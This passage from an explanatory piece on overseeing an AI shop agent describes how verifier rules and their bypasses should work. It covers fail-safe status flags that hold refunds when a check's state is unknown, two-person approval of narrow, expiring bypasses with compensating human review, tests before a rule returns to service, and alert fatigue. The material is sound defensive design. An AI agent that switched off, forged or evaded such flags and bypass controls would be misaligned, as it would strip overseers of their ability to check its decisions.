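The flag starts as "unknown", and only positive evidence can change it to "active". A failure anywhere in the chain stops that evidence, and the flag then changes by itself, as with the always-firing alarm described earlier. The flag must run outside the verifier, and the enforcement point must read it directly, so that refunds stop even if nobody is looking at the screen.

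Holding refunds whenever the state is unknown will sometimes interrupt the shop needlessly. If the network loses 1% of probe results at random and a probe runs every ten minutes, a flag that changes after one missing result would stop refunds about 526 times a year. Waiting for two missing results in a row would reduce this to about five times a year, but would let about 140 decisions through before the flag changes. Network faults tend to last more than a moment, so the real number would probably be higher.

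Each of the three rules needs its own flag, since one can stop while the others work. An overall flag on the main screen can show the worst of the three states, with the details one click away. The shop also has to list what each rule depends on, because the flag must show when a rule has lost essential support, as the regulator required at River Bend. If the order system stops supplying the account that originally paid, the flag for the receiving-account rule should change to "bypassed", even though the verifier is still running.

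### Approving and ending a bypass

Suppose the shop recalls a kettle, and the language model that checks messages about customers' legal rights starts blocking correct answers about the recall. The customer-service manager asks for a bypass at 2 p.m. The request would contain:

- **Owner:** the manager, by name.
- **Scope:** the legal-rights rule, only for messages about this kettle.
- **Reason:** the rule is blocking correct answers about the recall.
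- **Expiry:** 4 p.m.
- **Compensating measure:** a trained member of staff reads each message before it goes out.

Keeping the bypass narrow makes the compensating measure practical. The agent makes about 830 decisions in two hours, far too many for one person to review, but perhaps only forty concern the kettle. The two refund rules stay on during the bypass.

Two people must approve the request. One is the manager, and the other should be the engineer on duty, who will be watching the flag. This follows the nuclear rule that the control-room operator gives permission, and resembles the two-person override in Arkin's design. One person should be enough to end a bypass or stop refunds, because doing either by mistake only causes a delay. If no second person is available at night, the affected messages have to wait.

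Requiring two approvals makes it harder for one person to switch off a rule by mistake or in secret. It does not guarantee a good decision, since both people may be under the same pressure to clear a queue of angry customers. The enforcement point should store the bypass request where neither the agent nor the verifier can change it. A signature from each approver would make a forged request easier to detect, as with signed verdicts.

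At 4 p.m. the enforcement point automatically ends the bypass. It then sends two test messages, one that the rule must block and one that it must allow. If both results are correct, the flag returns to "active". If either is wrong, the flag changes to "unknown" and the affected messages wait for a person. The second test matters because the manager asked for the bypass after the rule had blocked correct answers, and without this test the shop could return the rule to service with the same fault.

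An extension needs a new request and two new approvals. The screen should show the total time since the first bypass began, because twelve two-hour bypasses in a row add up to a full day without the rule.

These procedures would have been useful even when everyone knew a check was off. OpenAI deliberately left its classifiers out of the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so staff would have learned nothing new about the classifiers from a flag. But if they had been required to add a compensating measure, they might have switched on another monitor before running the tests.

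### Warnings that people stop noticing

Staff may learn to ignore a flag that is always on, much as staff at the Mayo Clinic routinely overrode some alerts for months. A status flag requires less of people than an alert that interrupts their work, but that could also make it easier to overlook.

Expiry dates stop a bypass warning from becoming permanent. If staff bypass each of the three rules for two hours once a month, the overall flag shows a bypass less than 1% of the time, so operators still have reason to pay attention when it appears. A rule whose bypass constantly needs extending is probably a bad rule, and the shop should repair or withdraw it instead of leaving a warning on the screen for months. Withdrawing a rule also turns off the warning, so it should require approval from someone more senior than the people who find the rule inconvenient.

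The display should be quiet when everything works, but not blank. Like Callaway's dark alarm windows, a blank screen could also mean that the display has failed. A small "active" label with the time of the last blocked probe avoids this ambiguity because the time changes every ten minutes. A sound is needed only when the state gets worse or a bypass is about to expire.

Holding refunds is the more reliable safeguard, because it works whether or not anyone notices the flag. Staff attention to the flag matters most during an approved bypass, when unchecked decisions can still go out and the compensating measure depends on people. The shop can test that attention with a drill in which it sets the displayed flag to "bypassed" while the verifier keeps running, then measures how long the staff on duty take to ask who approved the bypass. Too many drills would become false alarms, so the shop should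 probably run no more than a few a year.
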